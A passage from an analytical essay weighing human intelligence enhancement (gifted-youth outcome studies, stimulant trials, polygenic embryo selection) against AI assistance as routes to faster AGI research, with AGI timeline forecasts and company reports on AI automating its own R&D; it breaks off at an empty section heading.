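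The most impressive results, those from the past year, show what people could do with a lot of AI assistance, and nobody knows how much they could have done alone. Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The record of mostly human work ends around February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour.

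## Studies of ability and scientific output

Psychologists and economists have measured the ability of several thousand children and counted what they produced over the following decades. This is the nearest substitute for rerunning the history of AI with more intelligent researchers. The results concern the slope of $T$, or how much faster more able people get work done.

### Differences within the top 1 percent

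The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in the United States in 1971. He and his successors had gifted children take the SAT, a university entrance exam for 17-year-olds, by the age of 13. Nearly all of these children would have got nearly everything right on an ordinary school test, so their scores would have shown little difference between them. A score of 390 out of 800 on the maths half of the SAT put a child in the top 1 percent for that age, so scores could still vary widely within that group.

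Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, used the study to argue against the popular belief that ability stops mattering beyond a certain point, often put at an IQ of 120. They split the top 1 percent into quarters by score and compared the top quarter with the bottom one. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, describe such a comparison for more than 2,300 people, over 25 years after the test. People in the top quarter were more likely to earn a doctorate, get a patent, publish scientific work or have an income in the national top 5 percent. Even the bottom quarter did much better than the general population, in which fewer than 2 percent of people earn a doctorate and about 1 percent get a patent.

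The top 1 percent starts at an IQ of about 135 and, by Lubinski and Benbow's reckoning, contains over a third of the whole range of ability. They also give results for two groups in the top 1 in 10,000 for either maths or verbal reasoning: 320 people from the precocious-youth study and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University.

| Outcome | Precocious-youth study | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
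| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |

About a quarter of the people in the study's first two groups, which covered the whole top 1 percent, earned doctorates. That is more than ten times the rate in the general population. Among people a hundred times rarer, the rate was 44 percent, less than twice as high. But a doctorate is a fairly low bar for people this able, and the 44 percent includes physicians and lawyers, according to Vanderbilt University (2014). Counts of degrees probably miss much of what separates the most able scientists from other very able ones.

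In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested whether high scorers do well because they get more education. They grouped 1,586 people from the study by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within each group, those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

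A single score also leaves out differences between abilities. Among 563 participants who also took tests of spatial ability, maths and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 percent of the variation in the kind of creative work they went on to do, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18 percent. An earlier paper, *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2007), found that the balance between maths and verbal scores at age 13 predicted whether people's later achievements were literary or scientific. An enhancement that raised IQ without raising spatial ability might help engineers less than the IQ figures suggest.

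The study's directors say there is "no threshold effect", and Vanderbilt University's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists the relevant papers under a heading that calls the ability threshold hypothesis falsified. The threshold they reject is a level above which more ability stops helping. The study doesn't test for a minimum like $a^*$. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) provides the closest thing to evidence of a minimum, citing work suggesting that people with below-average reasoning in childhood seldom achieve much creatively later in life. That minimum is for ordinary creative achievement and is too low to be of much interest here.

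### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six very hard problems and a maximum score of 42. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced 4,711 contestants from 1981 to 2000. Each extra point was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.5 percent more citations. If these percentages compound, a ten-point lead is associated with roughly 30 percent more publications and 55 percent more citations. All of them were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so this is good evidence that differences in ability still matter at the very top.

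Perhaps the score itself helps, by giving a teenager confidence or a place at a better university. Agarwal and Gaule couldn't test this directly, but they could test whether medals help, because students just above a medal cut-off are about as able as those just below it. In their online appendix, they found little sign that a medal made a difference.

They also found that participants from low-income countries went on to produce 34 percent fewer publications and receive 56 percent fewer citations than people from rich countries with the same talent. The two results can be put on one scale. To make up a 34 percent shortfall at 2.6 percent per point, a student would need

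$$\frac{\ln(1/0.66)}{\ln 1.026} \approx 16 \text{ extra points},$$

and the same sum for citations gives about 19. This stretches the percentages further than they probably deserve. Still, growing up in a rich country seems to be worth as much as a very large difference in mathematical talent, and nobody has to alter a brain to provide it.

### What the correlations leave open

Neither study tested the effect of raising anyone's ability. Clever children often also have educated parents, good schools and teachers who expect a lot of them. In a comment on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, a reader quotes the writer Erik Hoel's complaint that 95 percent of the participants in one follow-up of the precocious-youth study had used some form of accelerated schooling. Since nearly everyone in that group had it, acceleration can't explain much of the difference between its members,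 but it could explain a good part of their lead over everyone else. Wai and Brown also report that gifted students who had more science and maths opportunities before university later earned more doctorates and patents, even after a partial adjustment for maths ability.

The link is also weak in the population at large. Wai and Brown report a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science, so people one standard deviation higher in ability would average about a fifth of a standard deviation higher in achievement. Most of that research relied on self-reported achievement, and it excluded gifted samples, so the true figure is probably higher. Other things matter too. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, followed 714 graduate students from leading science departments for 25 years, and those who became leaders in their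 fields tended to work longer hours and focus more on their work.

Some of these rewards also depend on being ahead of others. Kwiek (2018), in *High research productivity in vertically undifferentiated higher education systems*, notes that a small number of scholars produce most of the work, and that small differences in talent turn into large differences in success because early success attracts more resources. A university with one tenured post to fill will give it to the best candidate, and there would still be only one post if every candidate became 10 percent better. Part of the advantage that abler people have today would therefore vanish if everyone were enhanced at once, although the part that comes from solving harder problems should remain.

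The data include no one more able than the most able people who have lived, so they give some idea of what would happen if many more researchers were as able as the best are now, but very little idea of what more able minds would achieve. Neither study covered AI research separately. Much of AI research is mathematics and programming, so I expect some of the pattern to hold there too, though perhaps less strongly because AI researchers also need a great deal of computing power.

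### A hundred thousand extra scientists

Bostrom (2008), in *Three Ways to Advance Science*, imagined a cheap, safe drug that improved all-round cognitive performance by 1 percent. Nobody taking it would notice much. But if all of the world's ten million scientists took it, he argued, science would speed up by roughly as much as if the world gained 100,000 more scientists, since

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100{,}000.$$

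Bostrom thought not even an Einstein or a Darwin could make such a great impact. A later version, in 80,000 Hours' *3 Ways to Advance Science* (2012), changes "roughly" to "at least" and adds that the true effect is probably much greater.

The calculation treats the number of people and their ability as interchangeable, which is nearly true for some work. If scientists spend the day labelling cells in microscope images, making each of them 1 percent faster has the same effect as hiring 1 percent more. In other work, more people can't make up for lower ability. A thousand average chess players who vote on each move will probably still lose to the world champion, and adding another thousand voters won't help.

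Ability might count for more than Bostrom's figure. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, suggested that publishing a paper depends on about eight separate abilities, such as finding a good problem, working on it, and knowing when to stop and write it up. If output is the product of all eight, someone who is 50 percent better at each produces $1.5^8 \approx 26$ times as much. A 1 percent improvement in each gives $1.01^8 \approx 1.083$, which is worth 830,000 scientists instead of 100,000. (I don't know of any good evidence for eight over three or twelve.)

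Making scientists 1 percent better might also add less to scientific output than hiring 1 percent more of them. Extra scientists add working hours, while a smarter biologist still has to wait for cells to grow. "1 percent better" also has no agreed meaning, since IQ points only rank people.

### Why progress doesn't keep up with effort

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the growth of knowledge to the effort that goes into it. Let $A$ be the level of some technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and $S$ the amount of research effort. A common version is

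$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \kappa\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of the technology.

The exponent $\lambda$ is usually taken to be between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of the newcomers will repeat others' work and the most promising projects already have people on them. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder it gets to improve a technology by the same percentage as it advances. If $\beta$ is above zero, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth.

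Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity in computer chips, whose density had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. They found that keeping up this pace required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so a highly paid scientist counts as more than one person. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline in research productivity as about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort every ten years to keep chip density growing at the same rate.

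A rough value for $\beta$ follows from these figures. Doubling every two years is growth of about 35 percent a year. If $\lambda$ is 1, research effort has to grow $\beta$ times as fast as density, so

$$\beta \approx \frac{6.8}{35} \approx 0.2.$$

Each doubling of density then takes about 14 percent more researchers than the one before, and over more than twenty doublings this compounded to a factor of 18.

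One reply, in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, questions the use of a constant percentage growth rate as the baseline. The latest doubling of chip density added millions of times as many transistors as the first, so it is not surprising that it took more people. Each researcher has become far more productive if output is counted in transistors. Whether the same figures show ideas getting "harder" to find therefore depends on the unit. Nobody knows the right unit for AGI, or how many doublings in any unit remain.

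Other economists have debated how widely the result applies. A follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the method outside the United States and found a similar decline. But in a 2025 paper using 45 years of data on American firms, Teresa Fort and colleagues found that patents per researcher had risen, and that the slowdown in firms' growth was mostly unrelated to patenting. These findings weaken the case for inferring a shortage of ideas from slow economic growth. They matter less for chips, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology directly.

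It is unclear where enhancement belongs in the formula. If smarter people are equivalent to more people, enhancement raises $S$, and the exponent $\lambda$ reduces the benefit. If they are better at choosing problems and avoiding dead ends, enhancement may instead raise $\kappa$, in which case $\lambda$ does not reduce the benefit.

### A five-point rise in average IQ

If average IQ rose from 100 to 105, the average person would barely notice, but the number of people far above average would increase a lot. A score of 145 is three standard deviations above a mean of 100 but only 2.67 above a mean of 105, so the share of people above it would grow about 2.8 times, from 0.135 percent to about 0.38 percent.

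If only those people matter to AI research, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, progress runs

$$2.8^{0.5} \approx 1.7$$

times as fast, and twenty years of work takes about twelve. Getting to this answer takes quite a few assumptions:

1. Everyone gains five points, the bell curve keeps its shape far out in the tail, and the gain is in ability and not just in skill at tests.
2. People below 145 contribute nothing, and everyone above 145 contributes equally.
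3. The extra people go into AI research at the same rate as the present ones, and get the training, pay and computers they need.
4. They are all at work from the first day of the twenty years.
5. The exponent $\lambda$ is 0.5.
6. Research effort would otherwise have stayed constant.

With constant effort, the value of $\beta$ doesn't affect the ratio of the two times, because ideas get harder to find at the same stages of progress whether or not anyone is enhanced.

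The second and fifth assumptions are the easiest to vary. The table shows how many years the work would take with other cut-offs and exponents.

| Cut-off | Increase in people above it | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ 130 | 2.1 times | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| IQ 145 | 2.8 times | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| IQ 160 | 3.9 times | 14 | 10 | 5 |

The precocious-youth study is evidence against a sharp cut-off, since even people in the bottom quarter of the top 1 percent got patents and published papers. Agarwal and Gaule mention a reported average IQ of about 140 for physicists with PhDs. If this is right, a cut-off of 145 excludes more than half of them. A lower or more gradual cut-off makes the speed-up smaller. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the five points that people already above 145 would also gain.

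The first assumption has failed before. Average IQ scores in many rich countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Over fifty years that adds up to 15 points, which by the same arithmetic makes people who score above 145 on the original scale about 17 times as common. Hardly anyone believes that people capable of first-rate science became 17 times as common. Much of the rise probably came from schooling and familiarity with tests, and an enhancement judged only by IQ scores could also raise scores without a matching rise in scientific ability.

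The sixth assumption makes the saving look larger than it would be in a growing field. If research effort were rising by 6.8 percent a year anyway, as it did for chips, more of the research would happen in the later years, and the twenty years would shrink to a little over thirteen.

Research could also gain more able people from groups that now produce few inventors. *The Lifecycle of Inventors*, by the economist John Van Reenen and others, reports that American children whose parents are in the top 1 percent by income are more than ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median income. Inherited ability could explain some of this gap, but differences in children's early test scores seem to account for only a small part of it. Another estimate is that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer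 families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families. That is a larger increase than the 2.8-fold one in the example, though not every inventor has an IQ above 145.

### When there is nobody to multiply

Every number in the table comes from multiplying the people who can already do the work. Suppose instead that building AGI requires someone to have an idea that nobody alive could have, however long they worked. If $N$ is the number of people available, the effort that counts is

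$$S = N \times P(a \ge a^*),$$

and for that step it is zero. Doubling $N$ leaves it at zero, and so does increasing the budget. Raising everyone's ability by a little also leaves it at zero, unless the increase carries somebody over $a^*$.

The bell curve hides this because it never quite reaches zero. Put the cut-off at an IQ of 200, and the formula predicts about a tenth of a person among the world's eight billion. Raise the mean by five points and it predicts about one. On paper, this is just another speed-up, by a factor of about nine. In the real world, a tenth of a person usually means that there is no such person, and the change would be from never to eventually. (No test can measure an IQ of 200 in any meaningful way, so the figures are only an illustration.)

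Enhancement is helpful if it shortens a finite $T$, and required if $T$ is infinite without it. The people in these studies got patents, published papers and solved Olympiad problems, all of which were already within human reach. Problems that no one could solve would not appear in these counts, so the results bear only on whether enhancement is helpful.

Each could also apply to a different part of the same project. AI researchers are making progress now, so $S$ is above zero for the steps they are taking. If a later step is too hard for everyone, adding researchers of present ability would get the project to that step sooner but not past it.

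## Trials and genetic studies of human enhancement

Whether enhancement could get anyone past such a step depends on how much ability it adds and how soon. People can already take stimulants, which act within hours. Some parents choose an embryo partly by its predicted IQ, but the child would need about 25 years to become a researcher.

### Drugs and implants

Healthy people who want to think better mostly use three prescription drugs: methylphenidate (Ritalin), modafinil and d-amphetamine. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies that compared these drugs with a placebo in adults who were not short of sleep. They expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference,

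$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{mean on the drug} - \text{mean on placebo}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

The overall standardized mean difference (SMD) was 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, and no effect was found for d-amphetamine. An SMD of 0.21 moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile on a test. The largest gains came from methylphenidate, with SMDs of 0.43 for recall and 0.42 for sustained attention, either of which moves the same person to about the 66th percentile.

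These are small effects on short laboratory tasks. Roberts and colleagues also left out 22 studies because they couldn't get the necessary statistics, and the missing results could have raised or lowered the averages.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested all three drugs on a harder task and found a worse result. The task was the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth 66, and two others each weigh 5 kg and are worth 50. The first has the best value per kilogram, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others, which together are worth 100. Choosing which experiments to run on a limited computing budget is a similar problem.

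Forty people aged 18 to 35 each came in four times, at least a week apart, and took a different drug or the placebo each time. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which. Participants found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs made no statistically significant difference. When they missed it, their knapsacks tended to be slightly less valuable on the drugs than on the placebo. They also tried harder, at least on methylphenidate and d-amphetamine. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones with the placebo. But each move of an item in or out of the knapsack added less value on all three drugs, apparently because they searched less systematically.

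People who made better-than-average moves on the placebo tended to make worse-than-average moves on the drugs. Bowman and colleagues argue that this was not regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones, because they randomized the order of the sessions. The result is still odd, because methylphenidate and d-amphetamine act on the brain in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. Researchers should repeat the experiment with more than forty people before anyone relies on these findings.

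*Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of many measures, including memory and creativity. The trial was large enough to detect medium effects but could have missed effects as small as the ones Roberts and colleagues found. Stimulants may well help a tired programmer keep working on dull tasks, and the extra hours would shorten $T$ a little. None of these trials suggests that stimulants let people solve problems that were too hard for them before, although users often believe the drugs make them cleverer.

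Brain implants have so far restored abilities that patients had lost. In 2025 a team in San Francisco and Berkeley reported that a woman paralysed by a stroke could speak through a synthetic voice at about 47 words a minute, and a team at the University of California, Davis, gave a man with motor neurone disease a voice that followed his attempted speech almost without delay. In 2026 researchers in the BrainGate trials reported that a paralysed man could type 22 words a minute by trying to move his fingers. These speeds are below the roughly 150 words a minute of ordinary conversation and the 120 of an expert typist. No published trial seems to have improved a healthy person's reasoning. The closest is a 2018 experiment in which electrical stimulation improved memory by about a third in epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons that healthy people don't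 have.

### How embryo selection works

Geneticists first compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test scores. This shows which genetic variants are slightly more common among people who score higher. Thousands of variants matter for IQ, nearly all of them very slightly. A polygenic score adds them up:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j b_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that someone carries (0, 1 or 2) and $b_j$ is the strength of its association with the trait.

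Parents who want to use such a score go through these steps:

1. The woman takes hormones so that her ovaries release several eggs, and a clinic fertilises them in a dish.
2. The clinic grows the embryos for some days, takes a few cells from each and reads their DNA.
3. A company calculates a polygenic score for every embryo.
4. The clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score to the womb.

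The procedure adds nothing to any embryo's DNA. It only changes which of the possible children is born, so the gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how well the score can tell them apart. IQ has a standard deviation of 15. If the score predicts a share $R^2$ of the variance in the population, the predicted IQs of unrelated people have a standard deviation of $15\sqrt{R^2}$. Brothers and sisters vary only about half as much genetically as the population does, so for embryos of the same couple this falls to $15\sqrt{R^2/2}$. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is then

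$$15 \times c \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}},$$

where $c$ is the expected value of the highest of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution.

With ten embryos, $c$ is 1.54. If $R^2$ is 0.05, the gain is $15 \times 1.54 \times \sqrt{0.025} \approx 3.7$ IQ points, and if it is 0.10, the gain is about 5.2. The table gives the gain for other values.

| Embryos | $c$ | $R^2 = 0.05$ | $R^2 = 0.10$ | $R^2 = 0.16$ |
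|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 10.6 |

Going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by only about 60 percent. All these figures are a little too high, because scores predict less well within families. Part of a score's accuracy in the general population arises because it correlates with ancestry or the home parents provide, and siblings share both.

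### How large the gain is in practice

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 11.5 points. They assumed that predicted IQ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.5 in the formula. No score came close to that in 2014, and none does now. Even with this assumption, they did not expect selection alone to have drastic effects within fifty years.

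Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used an existing polygenic score that explained 4.3 percent of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They paired these men's genomes at random, simulated the embryos each pair might produce, and compared the top-scoring embryo with the average one. The gain was about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, and about 3 with ten.

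They also calculated the uncertainty for one child. Their optimistic example assumed that the score alone explained 15 percent of the variance, and that the score and the parents' IQs together captured all the genetic influence. Average parents choosing from ten embryos could then expect a child with an IQ of about 106, but the 95 percent interval ran from 88 to 125, and the chance of a child below the population average was about one in four. For height, which geneticists can predict much better, the team tested the scores on real families with about ten adult children each. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, written by some of the same researchers.

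NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes Herasight, which sells parents embryo screening for health risks and for traits such as height, longevity and IQ. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticises a rival, Nucleus, whose software lets parents compare up to 20 embryos on hundreds of traits. The article objects that there is no definitive set of genetic markers for intelligence.

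Herasight reports that its score explains about 16 percent of the variance in a short reasoning test taken by volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. According to the company, earlier scores had explained no more than 10 percent. The company also tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings, which is the right test for embryos. Among unrelated people, someone one standard deviation higher on the score did 0.41 standard deviations better on the test. Between siblings the figure was 0.36, so the score lost about an eighth of its effect. Using the sibling result, the gain from ten embryos is

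$$15 \times 0.355 \times \frac{1.54}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 5.8 \text{ points}.$$

Herasight argues that the true gain is larger. The test has only 13 questions, so luck and inattention make its scores less accurate. Its reliability is about 0.61, and the company corrects for this by dividing the sibling figure by the square root of that number. This raises the sibling figure from 0.355 to 0.456 and the gain to about 7.4 points. The correction is standard, and parents presumably care more about ability than about one short test. But it depends on an accurate reliability estimate, and outsiders cannot check how the company built its score because it has kept the details secret.

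*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by an independent critic, gives nearly the same number but presents it as much less impressive. It starts from a large study of siblings, which suggested that the common variants used in these scores can explain at most 14 percent of the variance in IQ within families. A perfect score of this kind would therefore gain about 6 points from ten embryos. The post compares this with the average difference of 8 points between two IQ tests taken by the same person within a month. Herasight's uncorrected result is just under the 6-point ceiling and its corrected result is above it, so the critic and Herasight still disagree about how much room for improvement is left. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which used a higher estimate of what common variants can explain, put the ceiling for ten embryos at 9 points.

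For most couples the gain will be smaller than any of these. Ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number, especially for older women, and not every transferred embryo leads to a birth. Carmi Lab adds that parents would probably select for several traits at once, and the healthiest embryo is often not the one with the highest predicted IQ. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants. Herasight found that its score kept 66 percent of its effect among African Americans and 59 percent among East Asian Americans.

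If everyone used selection, a gain of a few IQ points per child could raise average IQ by something like the five points considered earlier. For any one family, selection mostly makes a slightly cleverer child a little more likely. It would almost never produce a mind unlike any that already exists, which the project would need if a later step turned out to be too hard for everyone.

### Repeated selection and editing

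Iterated embryo selection could in theory do that by running several generations of selection in the laboratory before anyone is born. Shulman first described its present form in 2009, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Scientists would score a batch of embryos, turn stem cells from the best ones into eggs and sperm, combine these into a new batch of embryos, and repeat. If each round gained 5.2 points and took six months, five rounds would gain 26 points in two and a half years.

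The real total would be lower. Each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs, and crossing the descendants of a few embryos soon leads to inbreeding unless many families take part. The score would also become less reliable, because geneticists calibrated it on ordinary people and it would be applied to combinations of variants that nobody has ever had. Still, with exceptional parents and enough rounds, the children might be more able than anyone alive.

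The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but apparently nobody has yet made a usable human egg this way. In 2025 a team in Oregon used human skin cells to make eggs that could be fertilised, but most of the resulting embryos soon stopped growing and the rest had abnormal chromosomes.

Embryo editing would change the variants directly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, targeting one gene in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A court later sent him to prison. If each IQ variant added a tenth of a point, raising IQ by five points would take fifty edits. If each edit worked 99 percent of the time, all fifty would work in only about 60 percent of embryos ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). The editors would also have to know which variants cause the difference,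 whereas a polygenic score can use variants that are merely near the causal ones. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". His company sells embryo selection, an alternative to editing, but few geneticists would disagree with him.

The first medical objection concerns IVF itself, which is expensive and uncomfortable and carries some risk for the woman. Variants that raise IQ may also raise the risk of something else. Carmi Lab mentions anorexia and autism, although Herasight found no increase in autistic traits among American children with high scores on its own test. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic screening experimental because most of the evidence comes from models rather than children, and *Ethical and social implications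 of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) reports warnings from professional societies that it is not ready for clinics. Many people also worry about a return of eugenics, or about rich families buying a further advantage. In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (2026), Martschenko and Trejo call for regulation because companies face no agreed standard of accuracy and need to disclose very little. Editing and iterated selection add the risk that an unnoticed laboratory mistake will harm a child, and perhaps that child's descendants.

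### A generation's wait

A child selected in 2028 will be 25 in 2053, about the age at which people finish a doctorate. A prodigy might do useful research at 18, in 2046. Jones found that by the end of the twentieth century, Nobel laureates and great inventors were starting their work at about 31, an age the child would reach in 2059. Better scores don't shorten this wait, and iterated selection would lengthen it by the time spent in the laboratory.

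Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary by decades, partly because they are about different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) was 2047.

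The condition makes the date look earlier than it is. If the chance of AGI this century is 80 percent and half of that falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

This is rough, because it multiplies medians from two different questions.

In July 2026, the forecast for the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, was October 2032. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve job-interview programming problems. A system could meet these conditions and still be worse at the job than a good lawyer or accountant. The forecast for an easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, was August 2028.

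The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company during 2027. In December 2025 the group moved its forecast for the full automation of coding to the early 2030s and its forecast for superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) to about 2034. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier after concluding that the time horizons METR measures were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. An AI that automates coding is not yet AGI, but the group expects it to speed up the rest of the research considerably.

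| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Age of a child born in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | Passes a short list of tests | 2028 | 0 |
| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | AI that does all of a company's coding | Early 2030s | 2 to 5 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | Passes a longer list, including the model car | 2032 | 4 |
| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Superintelligence | About 2034 | 6 |
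| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beats strong professionals at all desk work | 2047 | 19 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats strong professionals at all desk work | 2050 | 22 |

The institute's survey, conducted in April and May, and the Metaculus dates both predate GPT-6 Astra. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

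If the Metaculus or AI Futures dates are right, the selected child will be in primary school or younger when AGI arrives. Enhancement could come first only on the institute's forecasts, and even then the timing is close. If AGI arrives this century, the expert median for its arrival is three years before the child turns 25. Including the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the child is somewhat more likely than not to finish a doctorate before AGI arrives.

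One child makes little difference to research, though, and selection reaches only people who use IVF. According to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology, clinics in the United States produced about 96,000 babies in 2023, or 2.6 percent of births. If each of those children gained five IQ points, and their IQs would otherwise have had an ordinary spread, the number above 145 would rise from about 130 to about 365. The whole American birth cohort already includes nearly 5,000 such children, so selection would add roughly 5 percent. Research would speed up by less than that if extra researchers bring diminishing returns. It would also take decades for these cohorts to become a large part of the workforce.

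Even on the slowest of these forecasts, embryo selection would probably contribute little to the first AGI. Iterated selection might contribute more, but only if scientists learn to make human eggs within the next few years and parents use them immediately.

These forecasts assume that people can build AGI without enhancement, using whatever AI assistance they have by then. If that assumption is false, the forecast dates will pass without AGI, and the selected children will have as long as they need. They would also have plenty of time if governments held AI back until enhancement matured, as some advocates of enhancement want.

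## Measurements of AI research now

Researchers at the leading companies already hand much of their daily work to AI systems, so AI assistance doesn't take a generation to arrive. This year the companies began to publish figures on how much work is handed over, and those figures are evidence about what limits AI research today. Adding researchers, making them more capable, and having AI systems do their work should all speed up research if it is short of human thought, but none of these will help very much if it is short of computing power.

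### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

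Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as AI that finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then builds, tests and deploys the solution without people.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic got these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree with 542 branches. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels, so a Claude model was grading the contribution of Claude models. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the change, because a modest improvement can push many tasks over the line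 between "collaborates" and "leads" at about the same time. The index doesn't measure speed either. A company could hand over a quarter of its tasks and still wait as long as before for experiments to finish.

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had done so. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work through many steps on their own) worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

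"Intern" seems a fair description of it. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an unclear outcome. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

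The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had grown a lot over the same period, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. That is probably true, but it leaves everyone else dependent on what the companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases patchy and the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting.

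### Research that outsiders graded

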